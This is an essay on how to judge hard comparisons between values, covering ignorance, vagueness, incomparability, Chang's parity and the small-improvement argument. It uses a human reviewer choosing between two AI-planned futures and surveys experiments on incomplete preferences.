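# Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity in judging unfamiliar futures

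## Four reasons why a future may have no clear ranking

A comparison is hard when neither option seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. The usual example is choosing between two careers. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) opens with another example, whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Philosophers disagree about what makes such cases hard. There may be an answer that the person judging doesn't know, or the word "better" may be too vague to give one. The two things may be impossible to compare, or they may be comparable but related in a way that everyday speech has no word for. This disagreement matters in practice when someone must approve or reject a future unlike anything people have lived through.

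Suppose an AI system, the planner, has drawn up two futures for humanity, and a person or public body, the reviewer, must choose between them. In the linked world, people feel one another's emotions directly, so nobody grieves alone, but they have very little privacy. In the scattered world, humanity lives in thousands of separate societies with very different rules. One bans most machines, another lets its members redesign their bodies, and the two may never hear of each other. Assume that both futures are safe and prosperous and that the planner describes them honestly, at any length the reviewer likes. The reviewer reads everything and still cannot say which is better. The two futures don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better health service in one would not settle the choice.

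Some proposals for advanced AI deliberately put a human judge in this position. They respond to a worry about systems that both plan and act, whose unchecked agency could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an "open agency" that divides the work. Generative models produce many plans, other models criticise them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. People can then read and reject plans that a single agent might keep hidden. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the choice among plans to humans with AI advisers. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, sketched a more formal version. In it, stakeholders receive reports on a proposed policy and on where the world is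 heading without it, then decide together whether to deploy it. He has since called that draft largely outdated, and ARIA (2025), the British research agency behind his current programme, reported shifting its funding from specialised AI systems to the programme's general toolkit. Dalrymple had little faith in unaided judgement and called people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", but his design and Drexler's both require humans to approve the plan. If the reviewer cannot rank the futures, that approval has to rest on something else, such as a default rule, a coin toss or the planner's own recommendation.

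### What a comparison needs

"Better" is always short for "better in some respect". In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. She calls this respect the covering consideration. A comparison therefore has three places, with A better than B with respect to V. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, she argues that some famous comparisons seem impossible only because V is left unspecified. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy.

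The reviewer's V is goodness as a future for humanity. The phrase means little by itself, but Chang allows a covering consideration to be just a list. "Goodness as a career" can stand for the pay, the interest of the work, the colleagues and the time left for family. "Goodness as a future for humanity" can likewise stand for closeness, privacy, freedom, variety of ways to live, and anything else relevant. The list ensures that both futures are judged on the same considerations, but it doesn't set their weights. The reviewer can easily judge that the linked world is better for closeness and the scattered world is better for privacy, but she has difficulty judging which is better overall.

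People can easily replace the overall question with an easier one. Chang imagines a judge at a piano competition who gives the prize to Anastice and defends the choice by praising her phrasing. Delightful phrasing is part of musical talent, but better phrasing does not show that a pianist has more talent overall. A reviewer who approves the linked world "because people will be closer" argues the same way. People can also replace V altogether. Someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach on wine glasses may want whichever is more enjoyable, find that they cannot predict how they will like the Bach, and choose by novelty instead. That is fine for a free evening. A reviewer who cannot tell which future is better, and approves the one that feels more familiar, has also changed the question, and her judgment of familiarity may be mistaken for a judgment of value.

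Sometimes the covering consideration does not apply to the things being compared. Neither the number four nor a dream has a taste, so a comparison of their tastiness can neither succeed nor fail. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls such pairs noncomparable, and distinguishes them from incomparable pairs, to which the consideration does apply but which still cannot be compared. Noncomparability seldom matters in practice, because people have no need to make such comparisons. The linked and scattered worlds are both full of people living lives, so "goodness as a future for humanity" applies to both. But if the planner linked people so completely that no separate persons were left, one might ask whether the result was still a future for humanity, and the reviewer would have to answer that before trying to rank it.

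### Better, worse, equally good

Once V is fixed, the relation "at least as good as" is enough to define "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". The linked world is better than the scattered world if it is at least as good as the scattered world and the scattered world is not at least as good as it. It is worse if the reverse holds. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Equal goodness is exact, so anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The small-improvement test, in which we check whether a slightly improved option is now better than its rival, depends on this.

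These definitions leave open the case in which neither world is at least as good as the other. Trichotomy is the thesis that this never happens with comparable things, so one is always better or they are equally good. Andersson and Herlitz note in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that lengths, weights and ages behave this way. Of any two things that have a length, one is longer or they are equally long. Chang thinks trichotomy appeals to people partly because they carry this picture over from length to beauty and goodness, but whether value behaves like length is in dispute.

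Chang argues against making trichotomy true by definition, which one could do by calling two things incomparable whenever none of the three relations holds. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call every pair of equally good things incomparable, and would seem to be making a mistake by overlooking a relation. So there must be some idea of comparability that does not depend on a fixed list of relations, and we can ask whether the list of three also leaves something out.

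Her own account of that idea uses positive and negative relations. A positive relation describes how two things do stand to each other ("better than", "as good as"), while a negative one describes only how they do not ("not worse than"). Two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, and incomparable if only negative ones do. The difference between incomparability and parity therefore depends entirely on what counts as a positive relation, but Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, remark that "positive value relation" has no clear definition and that philosophers rely on an intuitive grasp of it.

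### Preferences are something else

A preference is a person's attitude, which can be right or wrong about which value relation, if any, holds between the two futures. A shy reviewer may strongly prefer the scattered world even though the linked world is better. A tired reviewer may have no preference between two plans even though one is plainly better.

Many decision theorists, however, treat a comparison as no more than a preference, and Chang leaves open whether covering considerations are objective. Others define value relations in terms of rational preferences rather than actual ones. As Andersson and Hsieh present the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, X is better than Y if reason requires a person to prefer X, and the two are on a par if reason permits preferring either one. A reviewer can still be wrong on this account if she prefers Y when reason requires her to prefer X.

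The distinction matters for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. Developers commonly show people two options and ask which they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people must generally pick one and cannot answer that the options are incomparable. Developers then fit a model to the answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) names the Bradley-Terry model as a common basis, and argues that forced choices can misrepresent a person whose own values conflict. In its simplest form, the model gives two options positive scores a and b, and sets the chance of choosing the first at a/(a + b). Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so anyone who reads them as measures of value has assumed trichotomy without arguing for it. If reviewers split evenly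 between the linked and the scattered world, the model gives the two worlds equal scores, whatever explains the split.

### The four explanations

Take the sentence "The linked world is better", with goodness as a future for humanity as the covering consideration.

According to the first explanation, ignorance, the sentence is either true or false, but the reviewer does not know which. If it is false, then the scattered world is better or the two are exactly equal. The reviewer may be missing facts, such as what a century of shared feeling does to children, or she may have the facts and weigh them badly. Either way, the futures have a definite ranking that she does not know. Epistemicism about hard comparisons is the view that all of them are cases of ignorance.

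Vagueness makes the sentence neither true nor false. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but others are borderline cases, and counting their hairs would not settle the question because "bald" has no exact cutoff. "Better" may have borderline cases too. A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague word precise. The linked world might come out ahead on a sharpening of "better future" that gives more weight to closeness, and the scattered world might on one that gives more weight to privacy. The ordinary meaning of the words does not determine which sharpening to use. People who explain hard comparisons this way can keep trichotomy. As Andersson and Hsieh describe the view, one of the three standard relations holds, but it is indeterminate which.

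If the two worlds are incomparable, the sentence is false, and so are "The scattered world is better" and "They are equally good". No other positive relation holds between them either. Under the strict test in Chang's handbook chapter, two items are incomparable only if, once V is fixed, every claim that some "positive, basic, binary value relation" links them is false. A "basic" relation belongs to a set that together covers every way of being comparable, and a "binary" relation relates exactly two things. Her earlier *Introduction* required only that no such relation truly hold, which let vague cases count as incomparable, but the handbook test excludes them.

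On the parity view, too, all three sentences are false, but the worlds are still comparable. They stand in a fourth positive relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". She explains comparability partly in terms of evaluative differences. Between equally good things, the difference is zero. Between incomparable things, there is no difference, not even a zero one. Things on a par, she holds, do differ in value, although neither is better. Someone who believes in incomparability and someone who believes in parity would thus give the reviewer the same three negative answers, and would disagree only about whether the worlds stand in a fourth relation.

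| Explanation | "The linked world is better" | How the two worlds stand |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | True or false, but the reviewer does not know which | One is better, or they are equally good |
| Vagueness | Neither true nor false | "Better" has no settled application to this pair |
| Incomparability | False | No positive relation holds |
| Parity | False | They are on a par |

Writing about AI sometimes uses a coarser division. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, distinguishes not yet knowing the right weighting of our values from there being no right weighting. This separates ignorance from the other three reasons but groups vagueness, incomparability and parity together, although they have different implications for whether trichotomy is true and whether the two futures can be compared.

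Different hard comparisons can have different explanations. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted both incomparability and indeterminacy, and Chang claims parity for only some hard cases. The linked and scattered worlds might be on a par, while we might simply know too little about another pair of futures to rank them. The reviewer may not be able to tell from her bafflement which kind of case she faces.

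### One word with several meanings

Much of the literature calls all this "incommensurability", but authors use the word differently. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, for options that are not equal in value though neither is better. Chang instead calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both, and such things can still be ranked. She observes that justice and mercy may have no common unit, yet justice may still be better than mercy for promoting a secure and legitimate state. So the reviewer cannot conclude that these futures cannot be compared just because nothing measures closeness and privacy on one scale.

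Andersson and Herlitz grant that Chang's usage fits the origins of the word "incommensurable", but for lack of a standard umbrella term they apply it to the whole family of cases, including vague ones. Andersson's encyclopedia entry with Hsieh uses the word only for incomparability and parity, where the three standard relations definitely fail, and not for vagueness. "Hard comparison" is safer than any of these usages because it doesn't imply a reason for the difficulty.

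"Incommensurable" has also been used for cases where the comparison is not hard. Andersson and Hsieh cite James Griffin's use of it for "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another. A reviewer who calls privacy and closeness incommensurable may mean only that no gain in closeness could make up for a loss of privacy, in which case she has already ranked them.

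## The small-improvement test and what it cannot show

The reviewer noticed that a slightly better health service in one world would not settle her choice. If the planner adds that service to the linked world and changes nothing else, the improved linked world is better than the original. Had the original been exactly as good as the scattered world, the improved version would have to be better than the scattered world, just as lengthening one of two equal sticks by a millimetre makes it the longer one. The reviewer compares again and judges that it is not better, so the two original worlds were not equally good.

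Chang calls this the Small-Improvement Argument and considers it the strongest existing argument for incomparability. She credits it to Ronald de Sousa, whose version of 1974 concerned attitudes of preference and indifference. Joseph Raz restated it in 1986 for rational judgments, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements. With the covering consideration held fixed throughout, it runs:

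1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally as good as B.

The claim that A is neither better nor worse than B rules out two of the three standard relations. Ruling out equality takes both claims about A+ and the unstated assumption that equal goodness is exact. Someone who wants to keep trichotomy for comparable things without calling A and B incomparable has to reject that assumption or one of the premises.

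Chang's main example compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. She fills in the details until neither seems the better career, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career has improved, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the money may only make the job better *as a legal career*, in which case the covering consideration has changed partway through the argument. Chang answers by rerunning the argument with careers in public interest law and corporate law, both judged as legal careers. The reviewer must likewise check that the better health service makes the linked world a better future for humanity, and not merely a better example of a linked world.

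Raz turned the argument into a test. In the passage that Andersson and Herlitz quote, he calls two valuable options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. His wording doesn't require the third option to be only slightly better. If two options were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so an improvement of any size that doesn't do this shows they weren't equally good. Philosophers use small improvements because it is easier to believe that a small one wouldn't make the option better than the other.

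Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the same premises. Raz concluded that the options are incomparable, which follows only if trichotomy is true. Derek Parfit and James Griffin used the argument to support the idea that some comparisons are rough. Chang uses it as the first step in her case for parity.

### A dollar at a time

The argument so far depends on judgments about a particular pair of careers, and a critic can reply that nobody knows enough about the two to make those judgments. Chang therefore gives an abstract version that requires no familiarity with the pair. She suggests that a philistine who has never looked at a painting could learn enough about what paintings are to see that some small improvements could not turn a painting from less beautiful than another into more beautiful.

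Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than some philosophical career, and its salary then rises one dollar at a time until it is better. The premise is that one dollar cannot change a career from worse than a very different one to better than it. If the legal career were either worse or better at every salary along the way, one of those dollars would have to make that change. So at some salary, the legal career must be neither worse nor better than the philosophical one.

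If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A difference of one dollar would then be enough to change it from worse to better after all. The careers are therefore not equally good at that salary, and none of the three relations holds.

The premise that an extra dollar can never take the career from worse to better also implies that the range of salaries where it is neither is at least a dollar wide. Exact equality, by contrast, would hold at only one salary, with the career worse at any lower salary and better at any higher one.

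Chang doesn't claim that every pair behaves like this. Two things might be so different that no amount of money could make one better than the other, although she finds such cases hard to come by, because a pitiful example of one kind is usually worse than a superb example of the other. Her argument needs only some pairs for which the money eventually matters. A more serious worry is that the argument resembles the ancient paradox that adds one hair at a time and concludes that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Critics suspect that her argument also depends on vagueness, in this case the vagueness of "better", but Chang denies this.

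### The two worlds with scores

An example with invented numbers can show what the test detects. It scores each world for closeness and freedom, ignoring everything else that matters in a future. The linked world gets 8 for closeness and 3 for freedom, and the scattered world gets 4 and 8. The better health service raises the linked world's scores to 8.2 and 3.2. If closeness has weight w and freedom has weight 1 − w, a world's total is w times its closeness score plus (1 − w) times its freedom score. The example assumes that every value of w from 0.4 to 0.7 is "in play", leaving open for now what "in play" means.

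| Weight on closeness | Linked world | Improved linked world | Scattered world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.55 | 5.75 | 5.95 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

The linked world's total is 3 + 5w and the scattered world's is 8 − 4w, so they are equal at a weight of 5/9, or about 0.556. The improvement adds 0.2 to the linked world's total at every weight, which lowers the break-even weight to about 0.533, a shift of about 0.02 in a range 0.3 wide. With or without the improvement, the scattered world has the higher total at the lower end of the range and the linked world has the higher total at the upper end.

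If 5/9 were the only weight considered, however, both worlds would score about 5.78, and any improvement to the linked world would put it ahead. The small-improvement test is meant to detect or exclude exact ties like this one.

If the whole range of weights is allowed, the planner would have to add more than 1.4 to both of the linked world's original scores to make it win at every weight, and subtract more than 1.3 from both to make it lose at every weight. The gap between these limits is 2.7 points wide and corresponds to the range of salaries in Chang's abstract version. An improvement of 0.2 makes little difference within it.

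### Different readings of the same range

The table doesn't say why there is a range of weights, and the explanations for hard comparisons give different reasons.

On the ignorance reading, one weight is correct and the reviewer knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. If it is 0.6, the linked world was better than the scattered world from the start. If it is 0.55, the original linked world was worse than the scattered world and the improved version is better, so adding the health service changed which world is better, though she could not tell. Either way, the premise that neither world is better was false. She just did not know which was better, and a person can easily slide from "I can't say that the improved world is better" to "The improved world is not better", which is the claim the argument needs. She might also average over the possible weights. If she thinks every weight in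 the range equally likely, the average is 0.55, and her expected totals are 5.75 for the linked world, 5.8 for the scattered world and 5.95 for the improved linked world. Her best bet is then the scattered world before the improvement and the linked world after it.

If the difficulty is vagueness, each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is a sharpening, and none is the correct one. The linked world is better than the scattered world on sharpenings above 5/9, worse on those below, and equally good at 5/9. But at 5/9 the improved linked world is better than the scattered world. So no single sharpening makes it true both that neither original world is better and that the improved linked world is not better than the scattered one. The same is true if one weight is correct. The premises can be true together only if several weights together determine what is better, or if no weights exist.

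Several weights might count because more than one is permissible. A reviewer who puts 0.4 on closeness and a colleague who puts 0.7 on it would then both be weighing the values reasonably, and "better" would mean better at every permissible weight. Neither the linked world nor its improved version is better or worse than the scattered world in that sense, so the argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows. Since it is permissible to prefer either world, Rabinowicz's account would class the two as on a par.

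The strictest form of incomparability uses no weights. One world is then better than another only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. The improved linked world is better than the original in this way, but it isn't better than the scattered world, because its freedom score of 3.2 is still below the scattered world's 8. The test therefore gives the same result as it did with a range of weights. It detects that equality fails, and all of these explanations predict that equality will seem to the reviewer to fail.

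A larger improvement could separate the last reading from the others. If the linked world's freedom score rises from 3 to 5.5 and its closeness stays at 8, its total at a weight of 0.4 is 6.5, just ahead of the scattered world's 6.4, and it wins by more at every higher weight. Without weights it still doesn't win, because it would need a freedom score of 8. A reviewer who judges the improved linked world better than the scattered one is therefore trading freedom against closeness, even if she can't say at what rate. Her answer still wouldn't show whether the rates she considers are guesses at a true one, sharpenings of a vague one, or alternatives that reason permits.

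### From value to preference

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete when there are two options between which she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes two models of how this can happen, and both closely resemble the range of weights. In a model Robert Aumann published in 1962, a person has several utility functions and ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every one of them. In Truman Bewley's model, she has one utility function but several estimates of the probabilities, and all the estimates must agree on the ranking. If the utility functions or the estimates disagree, she has no ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti speak of imprecise tastes in Aumann's case and imprecise beliefs in Bewley's. A reviewer unsure how much closeness matters has imprecise tastes,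 while one unsure what shared feeling would do to children has imprecise beliefs.

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about hard comparisons. In *Hard Cases of Comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2017) presented their study as the first to test the usual claims about such cases, including the claim that people's reasoning about them violates transitivity. In the small-improvement argument, neither the linked world nor the scattered world is better, and neither the scattered world nor the improved linked world is better, but the improved linked world is better than the original linked world. "Neither is better" is therefore not transitive, unlike equality.

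Economists have run many more experiments, mostly with money at stake, to distinguish people who lack a preference from those who are indifferent or merely unsure of the facts. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an indecisive person who has to choose will still choose something, and someone with complete preferences could have chosen the same thing. Experimenters therefore have to give people a task other than simply choosing between the options.

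### Paying to postpone

Danan's solution was to let people put off the decision. He assumed that a person is indecisive between two options exactly when she would rather postpone the choice than commit now to either. In the experiment that followed, people attended two laboratory sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. They could decide in the first session or wait for the second. An indifferent person might wait for no particular reason, so people who decided immediately received a small bonus, and anyone who waited gave up that money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) concluded in *Are preferences complete?* that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

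Giving up the bonus shows that a person is not indifferent between deciding now and deciding later, but she may have other reasons to wait. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) lists several: she may have unstable preferences, like to keep her options open, want to randomise, or need time to learn. Likewise, a reviewer who gives something up to delay her decision by a month may think she is simply ignorant and expect to learn in that time which world is better. If she believes the two worlds are incomparable, she has little reason to give anything up, because they will still be incomparable next month, so her refusal to do so is no evidence that she has a ranking.

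Later experiments compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that most of those who deferred departed from the standard model of rational choice mainly by hesitating rather than by making contradictory choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than the standard one did. Some evidence also suggested that people who had to choose learned their preferences during the experiment without new information. If so, some people who postpone may have a preference they haven't yet worked out. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) asked whether choices became more orderly with practice or whether the main rival explanation, plain indifference, could account for the changes. They showed 308 people in Britain and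 Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times each, without feedback, and let them defer at a cost.

### Leaving it to chance

Other experimenters let people hand the decision to a random device. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave 55 participants at Maastricht University 21 choices between two urns. The prize was €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour. One urn always held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over the 21 choices. Participants could pick an urn, or tick a middle option to state that they were indifferent and let a fair device pick for them.

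Someone with a single estimate of her chances in the unknown urn should use the middle option at most once, when the known chances match that estimate. Cettolin and Riedl excluded everyone who had made an obviously bad choice at either end of the series, which left 35 people. Of these, 48% used the middle option at least twice, most of them in consecutive choices. Careless participants might do this too, so the experimenters ran the task with 50 other people and replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50. Of the people in this analysis, 90% used the middle option at most once. A certain payment involves no unknown chances to estimate, so the result supports the idea that the unknown urn caused the repeated use of the middle option. In a third experiment, with 53 people, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. Use of the middle option shifted towards known urns with higher chances of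 winning, as a model with several estimates predicts.

A cautious person might choose the random device because she likes spreading her risk between a known urn and an unknown one. She would then have a complete preference for hedging rather than a missing preference. The published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added a task to separate these two explanations. According to Halevy and his colleagues, the method measured how much people would pay to randomise, with a refusal to pay anything taken as a sign of a missing preference. About half of the people who had repeatedly chosen the device behaved as if they lacked a preference, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations.

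In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, by contrast, Ong and Qiu (2023) treat willingness to pay for a random choice as a sign of indecision, since an indifferent person would have no reason to pay for one. They ran a bargaining game with 192 people, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other, the receiver, either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When the offer is insultingly low, the receiver has to choose between money and fairness. Receivers could accept or reject each unequal offer outright, or set a probability of accepting it, and 86.5% set intermediate probabilities for two or more offers. Of those who randomised, 66% would also pay something to have the random choice count instead of their outright decision.

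The scored worlds show how the same missing ranking can lead to either behaviour. A fair coin toss between the original linked world and the scattered world has an average total of 5.7 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.85 at a weight of 0.7. Suppose the reviewer judges each option by its lowest total, as cautious people do in Ong and Qiu's model. The linked world gets 5.0, the scattered world 5.2 and the toss 5.7, so she would pay for the toss. Suppose instead that she prefers one option to another only when it wins at every weight. The toss loses to the scattered world at one end of the range and to the linked world at the other, so she doesn't prefer it to either and has no reason to pay for it. The weights are the same in both cases and leave the two worlds unranked, so the difference comes from her decision rule.

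Paying to randomise is good evidence against indifference, but a person who likes hedging may also pay. Tossing the coin when it is free is weaker evidence, because indifferent people can do that too. The toss looks the same whether the weights are unknown, vague or all permissible, so a reviewer cannot use it to tell these cases apart.

### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti used a more direct method, letting people say when they could not rank two options. They recruited 639 people online and showed them pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it wasn't and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them the same, or say they did not know their ranking. An algorithm used the rankings, but not the "don't know" answers, to predict what each participant would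 choose in a new case, and paid them accordingly. Guessing a ranking instead of answering "don't know" could therefore lead to a worse prize.

39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They did not seem to confuse it with indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and "don't know" between very different ones. The linked and scattered worlds are very different, so 3% is probably a poor guide to how often a reviewer will be stuck. In another treatment, with 200 new people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as awkward sums, and 76% said "don't know" at least once.

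Nielsen and Rigotti also tried to find out whether beliefs or tastes caused the incompleteness. Among people unsure of the chance of a verb, 43% said "don't know" at least once, against 36% of people who were sure of it. When the experimenters told about 300 other people the probability, 37% still said "don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from tastes, in this case attitudes to risk, and that giving such people more information would be wasted effort. Similarly, better forecasts of life in the linked world might not help the reviewer if her trouble is deciding how much closeness should count. The experiment doesn't show whether she has a definite view about closeness that she hasn't discovered, or no definite view.

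Participants also faced the same pairs with only two answers available. About 95% of them at least once chose the gamble they had ranked lower when all four answers were open. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as incompleteness that people reveal without reporting it. Some may be slips, but random slips would not explain why reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants most often said they could not rank. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* adds a reason to record the extra answers when people judge options for an AI system, because indifference shows where there is room to compromise and conflict shows where the moral difficulty lies.

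Halevy and his colleagues point out that the "don't know" method doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is always in a participant's best interest, and that a person who would prefer to randomise has no way to indicate this to the algorithm. Another design lets people pick several options from a menu at once. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) used it for choices without risk. Stable preferences, with or without ties and gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60% of the participants well.

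The small-improvement test also assumes that preferences are transitive, but actual preferences can be intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that are both incomplete and intransitive, whereas the usual models drop only one of completeness and transitivity. The test infers that two options are not equal from the fact that an improved version of one is not preferred to the other. Someone with circular preferences could be indifferent between two options and still not prefer the improved version of one to the other.

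### Missing preferences where there is an answer

The experiment by Halevy and colleagues separates the explanations most carefully. They asked 218 University of Toronto students to look at pairs of shapes and bet on which had the larger area, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wanted the money, so differences in taste could not affect the choices. For each of the two bets, students stated, as a single number or a range, what chance of winning the prize in a lottery they would accept instead. They could then bet on one shape or set the odds for a random draw to choose for them.

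A student with one estimate gives two numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3, and randomises only when both are 0.5. A student who likes to hedge has more freedom, but her three answers must still be consistent. Halevy and his colleagues show that no complete preference in a very broad class, including preferences for hedging, could lead her to give a range from 0.45 to 0.55 for each shape and then split the bet evenly. They attribute such answers to a missing preference.

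Students randomised in 63% of rounds. Of those rounds, 32% fitted indifference, 38% fitted hedging, and 30% fitted neither. The 30% is a minimum, because a student without a preference may happen to give answers that look like hedging. The measure of "cognitive uncertainty" that the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber used in 2023 would separate these groups less well. Halevy and his colleagues describe it as a person's confidence in a single estimate she has reached. Low confidence doesn't show that she lacks a preference, since she may still know which option she prefers.

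Two of the rounds are especially useful for the question of futures. One showed a pair of squares, and the other showed a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. To compare squares, a student needs only one side of each, but rectangles differ in both length and width. Students bet correctly about equally often, 58% of the time with the squares and 55% with the rectangles. Yet half of them put both chances at exactly 0.5 with the squares, and only 18% did with the rectangles, where ranges became more common, rising from 32% to 54%. Having more than one dimension to combine made students less willing to call it a tie, and the linked and scattered worlds differ in far more than two dimensions.

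However, one shape in each pair was larger, and measuring them would have shown which. The students who gave those inconsistent answers lacked a preference between two bets only because they did not know the areas. Similarly, a reviewer could be sincerely unable to rank two futures, and pass every test meant to rule out indifference, even though one future was better.

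## Ignorance: when there is an answer the reviewer lacks

The Toronto students who could not choose between two rectangles were missing one kind of fact, the rectangles' areas, but a reviewer of the linked world could be missing five kinds. Even an honest planner may be unable to supply all the missing facts.

The reviewer may not know what will happen. Shared feeling might make people kinder, or one person's panic might spread through a city in minutes. Better forecasts or a small trial would help with questions like these.

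She may know all that and still not know what living there is like. The planner can tell her that people in the linked world feel a stranger's grief within a second of it starting, and describe what happens in their brains when they do. But she has only ever felt her own grief, and reading the description doesn't let her feel anyone else's.

The reviewer may not know what people there will come to want. Someone who grows up linked might think of privacy as a kind of loneliness, so the loss that troubles her most might hardly trouble the people who live with it. Even if she learned this, she would still have to decide whether to judge the world by her wants or theirs.

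The reviewer may not know how much weight each value should have. In the scored example, the linked world was better only if closeness had a weight above 5/9. Her uncertainty about the weight is ignorance only if there is a correct weight.

Finally, there are possibilities that nobody has thought of. No one can give a real example, because writing a possibility down requires thinking of it. A planner might have missed the possibility that people in the linked world could learn to transmit counterfeit affection, but now that it is on the list, the reviewer can treat it as another question about what will happen and ask how likely it is.

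### The case for a hidden answer

Donald Regan, a philosopher and legal scholar, holds that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. On this view, every hard comparison is a case of ignorance, unless the difficulty comes from vague wording. Few philosophers agree. Morton (2000), in a review of *Incommensurability, incomparability, and practical reason*, says Regan's arguments amount to the observation that people who cannot compare two things often can after thinking for longer. Regan adds, on Morton's account, that they often have a moral duty to do that thinking.

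Regan also defends what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong commensurability, the thesis that a single common value gives the true ranking in every conflict between values. If closeness and privacy both mattered for the sake of some further value, the reviewer could rank the two worlds by working out how much of that value each contains. But epistemicism requires only that there be a true ranking in every case, and the value that determines it could differ from case to case.

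Regan is right that reflection often helps, but this is weak evidence about the comparisons that stay hard. The comparisons people have settled by thinking were cases of ignorance, but those that remain after years of thought may have remained because they are different. Morton adds that reflection can also make someone less sure of a ranking they began with and leave them torn. He also points out that we are sometimes morally obliged not to look for a trade-off, as other contributors to the volume argued about friendship and money. That is a good reply to the claim about duty, but it doesn't show that there is no answer, because a person can be right to refuse to put a price on friendship even if a true price exists.

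Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend a similar conclusion for quite different reasons. They argue that the logic of words like "better", "healthier" and "funnier" guarantees that any two things the word applies to stand in one of the three standard relations. One of their arguments starts from the platitude that a good career is better than a career that isn't good. The same seems true of futures.

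Suppose that one version of the linked world falls just short of being a good future, and that a second version, with a slightly better health service, is good. Then at least one of the comparisons between the scattered world and these two versions has an answer. If the scattered world is a good future, it is better than the first version. If it is not, the second version is better than it.

Someone who believes in gaps could reply that gaps never cross the line between good and not good. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, because weighing closeness against freedom is no easier near that line than elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", and each would need a line that no gap crosses. The other reply is to deny the platitude. Johan Gustafsson does this for "good", because he thinks the platitude conflicts with incomparability.

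This is a serious argument that a ranking exists, but it doesn't depend on how much anyone knows, and it gives the reviewer no reason to expect that she could find the ranking. Dorr and his colleagues attribute the difficulty of hard comparisons to the vagueness of words like "better", not to a lack of information. Some philosophers explain that vagueness as ignorance of a hidden cutoff.

### Coffee and tea

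Epistemicism is a claim about every hard comparison, so a single counterexample would refute it. Chang looks for one in a case where ignorance seems impossible. You taste a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is warm and fragrant. You judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to you than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on this comparison because it is only about how the drinks taste to you. Chang argues that if you are nevertheless wrong, you could never find out which drink tastes better to you.

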